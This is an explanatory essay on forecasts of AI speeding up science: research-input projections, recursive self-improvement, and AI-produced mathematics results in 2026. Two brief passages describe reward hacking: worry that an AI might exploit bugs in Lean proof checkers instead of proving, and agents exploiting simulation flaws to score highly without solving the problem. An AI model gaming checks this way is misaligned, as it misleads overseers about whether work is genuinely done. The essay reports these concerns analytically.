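Some improvements need no new instrument. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* mentions methods that join pieces of DNA in one step instead of several. McCarty suggests replacing *E. coli*, which divides about every 20 minutes, with a salt-marsh bacterium that divides every 9.4 minutes. Robot laboratories could also reduce the time people spend on routine handling.

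### Does Amodei overestimate the limits?

Several readers on the forum LessWrong thought Amodei's forecast was too cautious. One objected that he seems to assume, without argument, that AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Another asked how anyone could be confident that the bottlenecks can't be avoided, when AI might put far more thought into a problem than humanity has ever spent on any topic. Someone also suggested that human-like robots alone could speed up physical experiments at least tenfold. An Anthropic employee gave odds of perhaps 30% to 40% that powerful AI would lead to things like nanotechnology and self-reproducing space probes within Amodei's 5 to 10 years.

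Amodei expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks this will matter less than people imagine, because extra intelligence achieves less and less once other things are scarce. He also says the pace he describes is probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence, so his forecast may be slower than what he thinks is technically possible.

The critics are right that a delay may not be permanent just because nobody has found a way around it. But they don't say what the workarounds would be or how long they would take to build, and a large amount of thinking alone does not answer those questions. In the four-step project, even unlimited thinking saves only two years unless it also removes or shortens experiments.

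In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen expects slower progress than Amodei does because he thinks human imperfections, laws and institutions will be greater obstacles. These constraints are harder to estimate than the length of an experiment because they depend on what people decide. A government that badly wanted a treatment might remove some of them quickly, as governments did in 2020.

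### What stays scarce when reasoning is cheap

DeBardeleben asks what would limit science if AI were better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly everything a scientist can do on a computer. In that case, AI could produce ideas much faster than anyone could test them. DeBardeleben expects selection, physical access, validation and institutional choice to remain scarce.

Selection means deciding which ideas to test. A facility might receive thousands of reasonable proposals and have time for only a handful. Even if each choice looks sensible, all of them could depend on the same mistaken assumption, so DeBardeleben recommends reserving some capacity for experiments that could prove that assumption wrong. Asking several AI models is only a partial safeguard, because models that learned from the same data may make the same mistake.

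Thinking for longer does not always produce better candidates either. DeBardeleben cites an experiment in which an AI system generated scientific concepts over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred rounds, it was still finding new connections, but its new concepts were no longer getting further from its starting point. At some point, running a test or starting afresh may be more useful than another round.

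Physical access covers the specimens, instruments and facilities that a test needs, along with the preparation and safety reviews that come first. Automation can reduce some of this work, but it can't supply a rare material on demand or recover a missed observation. Validation means establishing what the evidence supports. An AI can give a detailed answer in seconds, but the measurements needed to support it may take weeks, and they are of little use if nobody recorded how the instrument was working.

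Institutional choice means deciding which research to support and which risks to accept. AI can prepare a risk assessment, but DeBardeleben argues that a person or an institution has to take responsibility for acting on it. Present AI systems can't take that responsibility, because misusing authority doesn't affect their own future the way it affects a person's.

DeBardeleben raises the obvious objection that capable AI should make selection and validation easier too, since both involve reasoning, and answers that reasoning can't provide a missing measurement or public legitimacy. This answer works better for some of the four than for others. Choosing experiments is largely a matter of thought, so AI could probably take over much of it, and people can change the rules about who may approve what. Physical access, and any validation that needs new measurements, look much harder to speed up.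 The paper's conclusion is also convenient for Los Alamos, since it implies that national laboratories' facilities and controlled data will become more important.

The argument is weaker in mathematics and parts of computer science, where a computer can both produce and check ideas. DeBardeleben notes that records for one long-studied graph problem have been broken unusually fast in 2026. In a laboratory science, millions of hours of AI work might achieve little if the instruments could not keep up. DeBardeleben suggests that each organisation look for the stage where work already arrives faster than people or equipment can handle it. That stage may differ between projects, even within the same laboratory.

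## Projecting how much research work AI can add

DeBardeleben starts from a world in which reasoning is already cheap. When that world arrives depends on how many AI systems companies can run and how well those systems do research. The research input that machines supply is roughly

agents running × share doing research × speed × quality

An agent is a copy of an AI model that carries out long tasks by itself. Speed is how much work an agent does in a week compared with a person, and quality is how much that work is worth compared with a human researcher's.

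### From chips to researchers

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate the first number for the research group Epoch AI. A shortage of fast memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so Li and Bye started from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027. They found that the chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents. By comparison, the world has about ten million human researchers.

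Suppose companies run 100 million agents and 5% of them do research. An agent that never stops works about four times as many hours a week as a person. If each agent hour is worth half an hour of a researcher's time, the agents add the equivalent of ten million researchers, which doubles the world's research input. If each hour is worth only three minutes, they add the equivalent of one million, a rise of 10%. The 5% and both values for an agent hour are guesses.

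Quality is the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. Multiplying by it can also mislead, as Vinge's example of the dog suggests, because a thousand agents that can't see why an experiment failed are no substitute for a researcher who can.

The share of chips used for research depends on how much they could earn doing other work. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* forecasts a shortage of computing power if present trends continue, especially for long agent tasks, and a rise in the price of the best models. A university that wanted a million agents to study ageing would then bid against banks and software companies. AI companies also use many of their chips for research on AI itself, which helps biology only later, through better models.

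### How fast the machine contribution is growing

The best-known projection is in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse. They estimated that the amount of research work AI could do was growing 25-fold a year. The number of chips available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and more efficient models let each chip do about ten times as much work as the year before. In late 2022, GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words). Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents.

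Human research effort grows about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe AI's contribution as growing 600 times as fast, because a 25-fold annual rise is an increase of 2,400%. That ratio depends on measuring growth over a year, and it exaggerates the gap. AI's contribution doubles about 4.6 times a year and human effort about once every 18 years, so by doubling rate AI's contribution still grows about 80 times as fast.

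Later estimates measure narrower things. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents had grown nearly twice as much as raw computing power. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates the growth of "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for better algorithms. It multiplies 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, and rounds down to ten.

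| What is growing | Growth factor per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Human research effort | 1.04 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 | You |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6 | Li |
| Effective compute | 10 | Genewein and colleagues |
| Research work AI could do | 25 | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* |

Li's figure draws on chip sales and an index of how well chips run agents, so more efficient models may bring further savings. But spending on chips can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if that growth stopped, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a given job at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

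Fast growth in machine research adds little to total research while the machine contribution is small. Suppose machines do 1% of the world's research, that amount grows 4.6-fold a year, and human research stays level. The first year of growth adds 3.6% to the total, about as much as new human researchers normally add. After three years machines do about as much research as people, and after six they do about 95 times as much. Total research input would therefore show almost nothing unusual until shortly before it took off.

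### How much progress the extra work brings

Each advance makes the next one harder, so ten times the research input brings less than ten times the progress. Suppose a field advances 1.5% a year while its research input grows 4.5% a year, and the work needed for each further 1% rises with the cube of the level already reached. Once the field has doubled its level, the same percentage gain takes eight times as much work. The exponent, 3, measures how quickly the field gets harder. At 1.5% progress a year, the work needed for each further 1% grows by about 3 × 1.5% = 4.5% a year, so the growing input is just enough to keep the pace steady.

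These figures are close to what Bloom and colleagues found for the US economy from 1930 to 2015, when research input grew 4.3% a year and the exponent was 3.1.

At 4.5% growth, all the research ever done amounts to about 22 years of work at today's rate. An ordinary decade adds about 12.6 more years of work at that rate, and an ordinary century adds about 1,980. Fitting the century's work into the decade therefore takes about 157 times the usual input. In general, if m is the multiple of the usual input over the decade, then

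years of progress = ln(1 + m × (e^0.45 − 1)) / 0.045

With m = 10, this gives about 42 years of progress.

Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate one another's work. One way to allow for this is to count only the square root of the increase in researchers, so that 100 times as many achieve what ten times as many would without duplication. Making a century of progress in a decade then takes about 25,000 times the usual research input.

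| Research input, as a multiple of the usual | Years of progress in a decade, no duplication | Years of progress if only the square root counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 42 | 23 |
| 100 | 90 | 42 |
| 157 | 100 | 47 |
| 1,000 | 141 | 65 |
| 25,000 | 212 | 100 |

The square root is a fairly pessimistic choice. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the increase to the power of 0.75, which would put the requirement at about 840 times. They also mention evidence that about half of the apparent duplication among humans comes from a fall in average ability, since the most talented people become researchers first. Adding copies of an AI would not lower average ability.

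The required multiple of a field's usual research input depends mainly on how fast that input was already growing. Research input for chips grew about 6.7% a year between 1971 and 2014. Fitting a century of further doublings into a decade would take about 860 times the usual input, even if no work were duplicated.

The formula implies that if input jumps to 157 times the usual level and stays there, 47 of the 100 years of progress arrive in the first year, when the problems are easiest. No field that relies on slow experiments could progress that fast. A steady ten years of progress per year is more plausible, but input would have to rise from ten times today's level at the start to about 900 times by the end.

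Once machines do as much research as people, growth rates like those in the earlier table could quickly raise total input to 157 times the human level. This would take a little over three years if the machine contribution grew 4.6-fold a year, and about five and a half years if it grew 2.5-fold a year. But chips add only thinking, while "input" in the formula includes everything research needs.

### The case for a century in a decade

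MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of formula with slightly different numbers: 1.25% yearly progress, 4% growth in input and an exponent of 2.4. They conclude that total research effort would have to roughly double every year for ten years. They then consider the decade after AI matches human researchers at thinking.

Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing because of limits on electric power, and that AI does not speed up its own development. The chips for running models double each year, and algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in the decade, which they say would bring more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario it grows 25-fold a year, or about 100 trillion-fold in the decade. (Solving their formula exactly gives slightly less generous answers. Effort has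 to grow about 2.2-fold a year to bring a century of progress, and the conservative scenario brings about 280 years. The difference hardly affects the argument.)

They raise the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for laboratories and equipment. The conservative scenario still exceeds this by a factor of 1,000, so they judge a century of progress in a decade "more likely than not". That decade would start soon after AI reaches human level at research, which they expect by 2045.

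They give several reasons why experiments would not hold progress back more. AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human thought into choosing the most informative experiments, and could learn more from old data. People who used to do the thinking could run experiments until robots took over. They also argue that overall technological progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth even if medicine stood still. Even if they could, patients waiting for treatments would still need progress in medicine.

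The weak point is the tenfold allowance for experiments. It comes from setting θ = 0 in the formula, which means that extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher assumption, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the easily divided work runs out and extra researchers achieve less and less. Progress then rises with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort raises yearly growth 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6%, while a thousand times the effort raises it only about sixfold. Neither figure allows for problems getting harder. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that on this assumption "the case no longer seems clear".

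So a forecast of a century of progress in a decade depends less on how fast computing power grows than on how well thinking substitutes for experiments. The first formula can give the same conclusion even if the estimate of computing power is off by a factor of 1,000, while the second puts that conclusion in doubt even if the estimate is right.

### When AI improves AI

AI can also do research on AI. Better AI would then do better research, which would produce still better AI. Good's intelligence explosion is an extreme version of this feedback loop, but the gains can also shrink with each round.

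Suppose AI does all the research on its own software, the number of chips is fixed, and each doubling of the software's efficiency lets those chips do twice as much research. The first doubling takes a year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. If each needs three times as much, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it needs more than twice as much.

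In the first case, the times add up to four years, after which efficiency would be infinite. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth and note that in finite systems, friction usually makes growth level off long before that. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite estimates that doubling research effort on software usually more than doubles its efficiency. They put the chance of an accelerating loop at about even.

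The example assumes that AI does everything. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper from September 2026 by a team led by Tom Cunningham of METR, a group that measures AI's abilities, drops that assumption. Its models describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The loop speeds up by itself if

(effect of efficiency on discovery) + (effect of efficiency on ability × effect of ability on discovery) > 1

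"Efficiency" is how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability, and "discovery" is the rate at which researchers improve that efficiency. The first term covers how past advances help or hinder new ones, which applies to any technology. The second covers AI's contribution to its own improvement. Human labour and computing power stay fixed, because otherwise it would be unclear whether the feedback loop or the extra money was causing the acceleration.

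The team then roughly quantifies the condition. Efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. Tripling efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. To keep the loop going, a seven-point gain must in turn triple research effort, which means raising it by roughly 15% per point.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI was giving engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain is about 9% per point. To reach the threshold, research would have had to become about 12 times as productive. The paper concludes that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

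That conclusion depends on the inputs. The paper also lists a newer estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. At that rate, with the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and a real fourfold gain would exceed it. But the fourfold gain is probably an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, while research effort also includes computing power for experiments. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a doubling is about 4% per point, so the loop probably hasn't passed the threshold on either estimate of efficiency.

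Passing it might speed up progress only temporarily. If AI makes one step of training far more efficient but can't improve another, the second step soon uses nearly all the computing power, as in Amdahl's law. Some improvements also have strict limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Many better algorithms may also show their full benefit only in larger training runs, which need more chips.

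More capable AI can extend the loop by bringing in more revenue to buy chips and data, although building factories and power stations takes longer than writing software. Politics can interrupt the loop, as it did in the first three months of 2026, when local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects.

Faster AI research also need not speed up the rest of science. Algorithms are easy to test, so AI may become very good at improving them without becoming much better at research whose results are slow or hard to check. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers this kind of narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could bring breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry while messier fields stay slow.

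### Has AI sped up AI research yet?

AI companies report using AI much more in their own research. According to OpenAI figures cited by DeBardeleben, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, the organisation would have had about four times the labour of its human staff, but if it were worth a tenth as much, the gain would have been about 30%. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per researcher running them, though more computing power may explain part of that.

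The spending has been growing even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. A year at that rate would multiply it about 4,000-fold, so it can't last long. The growth suggests that the researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how much faster they make discoveries.

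Even a real fourfold increase in labour would make research less than four times as fast. One estimate puts researchers' salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour counts for a third of research effort and can partly replace computing power, quadrupling it raises the total by about 60%. The gain is smaller if labour can't replace computing power.

Anthropic's figures have similar problems. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more progress. A better sign comes from a test of research decisions, because choosing what to try next is one of the skills people most often expect AI to lack. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in this test, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

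AI models have mixed results on set tasks that test two skills researchers need. According to company documents that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites, recent models generally do better at optimisation problems than people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on them, but they often fail at complex debugging.

The evidence that AI does a great deal of research work is therefore much stronger than the evidence that AI research as a whole has sped up. Companies could narrow this gap by publishing how they divide spending among researchers, experiments and agents, and how much progress each extra point of AI ability brings. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks for these figures, and found no public data on what companies spend running agents for research.

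### What forecasters expect

Forecasters have given probabilities for several related events, some of which are much easier to bring about than others.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | MacAskill and Moorhouse | AI's work on its own software drives accelerating progress | About 50% |
| August 2025 | Experts in a METR pilot study | Growth of effective compute triples by 2029 | 20% |
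| August 2025 | Superforecasters in the same study | Growth of effective compute triples by 2029 | 8% |
| May 2026 | Jack Clark of Anthropic | By the end of 2028, an AI exists that could build its own successor without help | 60% |

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. METR's question, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports together with Clark's forecast, is the most useful of these because it concerns a measurable change in pace. But the forecasters answered it more than a year ago, when coding agents had been on the market for only a few months and most of the evidence above did not exist.

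Clark's 60% is for an AI building its successor without help, which is a different event from METR's. An AI could do that no faster than people would if it had to wait for the same training runs and experiments, so someone could consistently give 60% to Clark's event and 20% to METR's. Clark also works for a company that sells AI, though he has seen research there that outsiders have not.

None of these probabilities is for a tenfold speed-up in biology or engineering. Deriving such a forecast from them would require estimating how many of the new researchers would work in that field and how much they could achieve with the laboratories available.

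## Evidence from mathematics and computer science

Mathematics and theoretical computer science show what machine research can do when it needs no physical experiments. In both fields, people and machines can produce and check ideas largely inside a computer. In 2026, AI settled some of their most famous open problems. Estimates of how much faster the fields now advance range from less than twofold to about a hundredfold, depending on the measure.

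### The results of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Result | Open since | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | 1946 | Mathematicians |
| July | The Jacobian conjecture is false | 1939 | Mathematicians |
| 8 September | Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up | On a famous list since 2000 | Lean |
| 5 October | The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses are false | 1990s, for 3SUM | Two theorists, who reworked the proof |
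| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis is true | 1859 | Lean |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Late 1970s | Lean |

Lean is a language in which people or machines can write proofs precisely enough for a small program, the kernel, to check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the statement follows from the axioms, no matter how the proof was found.

The Riemann hypothesis says that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some known exceptions, all lie on one line. It limits how far the number of primes can stray from its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's model Claude and released 17 million lines of Lean code. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and that he credits Claude with the decisive idea.

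In August, Claude had already raised the share of zeros that mathematicians could prove to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%, and Anthropic had its own mathematicians examine the result. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and delegated the vetting to 60 copies of itself. The mathematician James Maynard said that none of these approaches offered a way to prove the hypothesis itself. He was judging the August methods, and a full proof followed three months later.

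The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the open problem was whether a smooth flow can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?*, Awan (2026) notes that the company used up to 10,000 agents over 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, about as many hours as 440 people work in a year. Awan points out that human research came first, which the 88 hours do not include. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that OpenAI wrote out its results fully in Lean. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University described progress with Alpöge on related problems, building on a programme that two other mathematicians started. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger result that a smooth flow can reach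 infinite speed in a finite time with no outside force.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, and theorists had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. An internal Anthropic model found a method that does. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof, bringing the exponent down to 1.9992. They also cut the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. Even for a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2% of the steps. The results matter because theorists had used the 3SUM assumption, and a similar one about shortest routes, to argue that many other problems have no fast solution. They now have to weaken or replace those arguments.

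According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The statement concerns two ways of combining the entries of a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent, which have almost identical formulas. Computers can calculate the determinant quickly, but the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

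OpenAI made its largest release on 6 October, publishing 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems. DeBardeleben reports that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of results. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported. About 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code, according to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics, which leaves roughly 400 for people to check.

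### Turning the results into a pace

A table of record-breaking graphs gives a more regular measure than famous theorems do. A graph here is a network of points and links. Its degree is the largest number of links at any point, and its diameter is the largest number of steps needed to get from one point to another. The problem is to find the largest graph with a given degree d and diameter k. No graph can have more points than

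1 + d × (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(k − 1))

A graph with degree 3 and diameter 2 can have at most 10 points, and one with 10 exists. For degree 10 and diameter 5, the upper limit is 73,811 points, but the largest graph known in January 2026 had 13,203. Anyone with a computer can check a new record exactly.

The table covers 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements across 80 of the 126 cells in 2026, up to 7 October. For comparison, *Table of large graphs with given degree and diameter* (Comellas, 2024) marks every record set since a May 2013 survey. Its January 2026 version marks 17 such records, one of them set that month.

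| Period | Records |
|---|---|
| 1994, one publication | 48 new values |
| May 2013 to January 2026 | 17 cells changed |
| 1 January to 7 October 2026 | 80 cells changed, with 192 replacements |

Cells changed about 80 times as fast in 2026 as they had on average since 2013, but few changed in those earlier years. *New record graphs in the degree-diameter problem* (Loz and Širáň, 2008) credits the 48 new values of 1994 to two researchers who used ordinary computer searches. In 2026, only 1.7 times as many cells changed as in 1994. This ratio probably understates the gain, because the records were harder to beat by 2026. Loz and Širáň had since run their own searches, and nearly 50 of the records in the January 2026 table were still Loz's.

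DeBardeleben warns that the historical log is incomplete and that the timing doesn't prove AI was the cause, but the individual entries make it likely. Almost every entry from 2026 in UPC's *Largest Known (Degree, Diameter)-Graphs*, a page of records for diameter 5, credits Claude, ChatGPT or another AI system. *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem* (Mizuno, 2026) describes raising two records by 18% and 11% in about six days of conversation with ChatGPT on its ordinary website. Mizuno gave general instructions, such as asking for a mathematical reason to expect success, and left the ideas mostly to the model.

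Counting replacements also gives small and large gains equal weight. For degree 7 and diameter 5, the record had stood at 2,756 points since 1994. It rose by two points on 5 October and by another 52 two days later. For degree 10, records in August added a few hundred points at a time, and then a different construction more than doubled the total to 33,397, raising the record from 18% to 45% of the theoretical limit.

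The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven Millennium problems in 2000, also without AI in mind. Mathematicians solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, in the first 26 years. AI helped solve two more between September and November 2026. That year therefore had about 50 times as many solutions as the average earlier year, but this figure depends on only three solved problems.

Formal proof-writing has sped up too. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean code in 11 days. People had expected this to take years. If it would have taken them three years, Claude was about 100 times faster.

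These figures make it hard to doubt that parts of both fields sped up more than tenfold in 2026. But they cover less than a year, and a century of progress in a decade would require that pace to last as the remaining problems get harder.

### Fame, age and easy checking

The age of a solved problem is weak evidence of how much longer people would have taken to solve it. If a problem has a 1% chance of being solved each year, the expected wait is 100 years whether somebody posed it yesterday or in 1859. Adding up the ages of the solved problems is therefore a poor way to measure progress, and would count the Riemann hypothesis alone as 167 years. Companies also aim at famous problems, which are famous partly because they stayed unsolved for a long time, so the problems they solve are bound to be old.

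Earlier forecasts give a rough measure of how early a result arrived. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that one forecast still put the proof in 2035 a week before it appeared. The proof therefore came 9 to 24 years before these two dates. Tao's guess already assumed AI help, so the gap does not measure how long humans alone would have needed.

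Yudkowsky also raises the possibility that AI had been solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence than the earlier results because people had named it in advance as a test.

A less biased estimate would start from a fixed list of problems. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9% of the 4,000 problems on its list. If mathematicians would normally have made comparable progress on 1% of them each year, the release equaled about nine years of progress on those problems. If the usual rate was 0.1%, it equaled about 90 years. Nobody seems to have measured that rate, and OpenAI chose the list, which could also bias the estimate.

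The evidence is also biased toward problems whose answers are easy to check. A search program can test millions of graphs and keep the best, but nobody can automatically score how much a new definition helps people understand a subject. AI has advanced most visibly on problems with a definite answer, so assuming the same speed across all of mathematics would exaggerate the gain.

### What became slow

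Checking the Riemann proof by machine took very little time. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker accepted the proof in just over three minutes and another in 28, both on powerful computers. Lean's own kernel took much longer. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998, but a team did not finish formally checking it until 2014.

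People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. They had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis, because its definition was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. A problem that uses unfamiliar concepts needs new definitions, which people have to check because a computer will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

The proof checkers also needed work. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and that the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers briefly spiked. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. Breitner built con-leche, the three-minute checker, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

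Proofs without Lean code take longer to review. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician publicised Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Once it was public, readers using AI models reported problems within hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). AI can therefore speed up ordinary review too, at least in finding errors.

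Understanding is slower still. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the Riemann proof from end to end. A version in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distil the ideas. They may need fewer than that suggests. Five days after the first version of the proof, another appeared that was more than 200 times shorter, at 76,000 lines of Lean. Computer checks by the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed the shorter version, though it is still not an explanation.

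How much this delay matters depends on who does the next piece of research. Suppose a result once took three years to find, nine months to check and three months to understand. If AI makes the first two steps almost instant, the process becomes about 16 times as fast, and nearly all the remaining time is spent on understanding. But an AI can build on a checked theorem before any human understands it. The Riemann proof contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and a machine can use any of them immediately. Human understanding limits the pace only if people have to choose the next problem or supply the next idea, or if progress is measured by what people understand.

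### Is a proof progress in itself?

Many mathematicians measure progress by understanding. On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. In their view, solving a problem is a proxy for the real aim of understanding it. Tao had said in March that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because a solution should require a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection. Williams thinks the Navier–Stokes proof is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet whether it contains ideas others can use.

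The reply is that a proof is progress in itself, because other results depend on it. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only what Alpöge proved became unconditional when the proof passed its checks. A cryptographer or programmer who relies on one of these theorems does not need to know why the hypothesis is true. The refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis is just as useful to a theorist who would otherwise have spent years building on it.

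This reply is convincing for results that people want to use, but much less so for problems valued mainly for the mathematics people expected to invent while solving them. A number theorist holds both views in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (Persiflage, 2026), telling students that understanding is the goal while also welcoming the proof as a new dawn. AI could also help with explanation, as the shorter proof suggests. The medallists object mainly to what companies choose to reward, which a company could change.

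### What remains open

The best-known remaining problem in computer science is P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Theorists generally expected its algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, to be easier to prove. After November's results, Aaronson wrote that a proof of P ≠ NP felt close for the first time. Lance Fortnow, who writes for Computational Complexity, sees no good approach and does not expect a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine. Forecasts that AI would take much longer to solve famous problems have just failed badly. That is a reason to distrust confident pessimism about P versus NP, but it does not provide a way to solve the problem.

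Alpöge's proof covers the Riemann hypothesis and its analogue for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Maier notes that mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for much broader families, which the proof leaves open. OpenAI's model made no reported progress on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. Of the 126 graph records, 46 stood until at least October.

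### What carries over to other sciences

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can test conclusively, including research on AI itself. Williams suggests instead that this kind of ability may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. Even if Yudkowsky is right about AI's ability, few sciences have tests as fast and exact as Lean's proof checks.

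The mathematical parts of other sciences should benefit most directly. Physicists need to solve equations, engineers need better algorithms, and biologists need statistical methods that extract more from the same data. AI can also search for designs that meet exact conditions a computer can check, as it did with graphs.

Simulations can filter ideas, but AI agents are good at finding flaws in the simulations that earn a high score without solving the real problem, as Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues warn in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026). Old data usually shows which things occur together, but not which causes which.

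Failed ideas also take up far less time in mathematics than in experimental fields. Claude's 650 failed ideas in August used only computing time. If each had needed a week-long experiment that depended on the result of the one before, the failures alone would have taken twelve and a half years.

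## Evidence from laboratories and medicine

Experimental scientists say that AI saves them several hours a week, but there is little evidence so far that their fields make discoveries faster. Much of the time saved is in reading, writing and analysing data. The experiments themselves take about as long as before, and in medicine, trials in people take up most of the time.

### Hours saved and work finished

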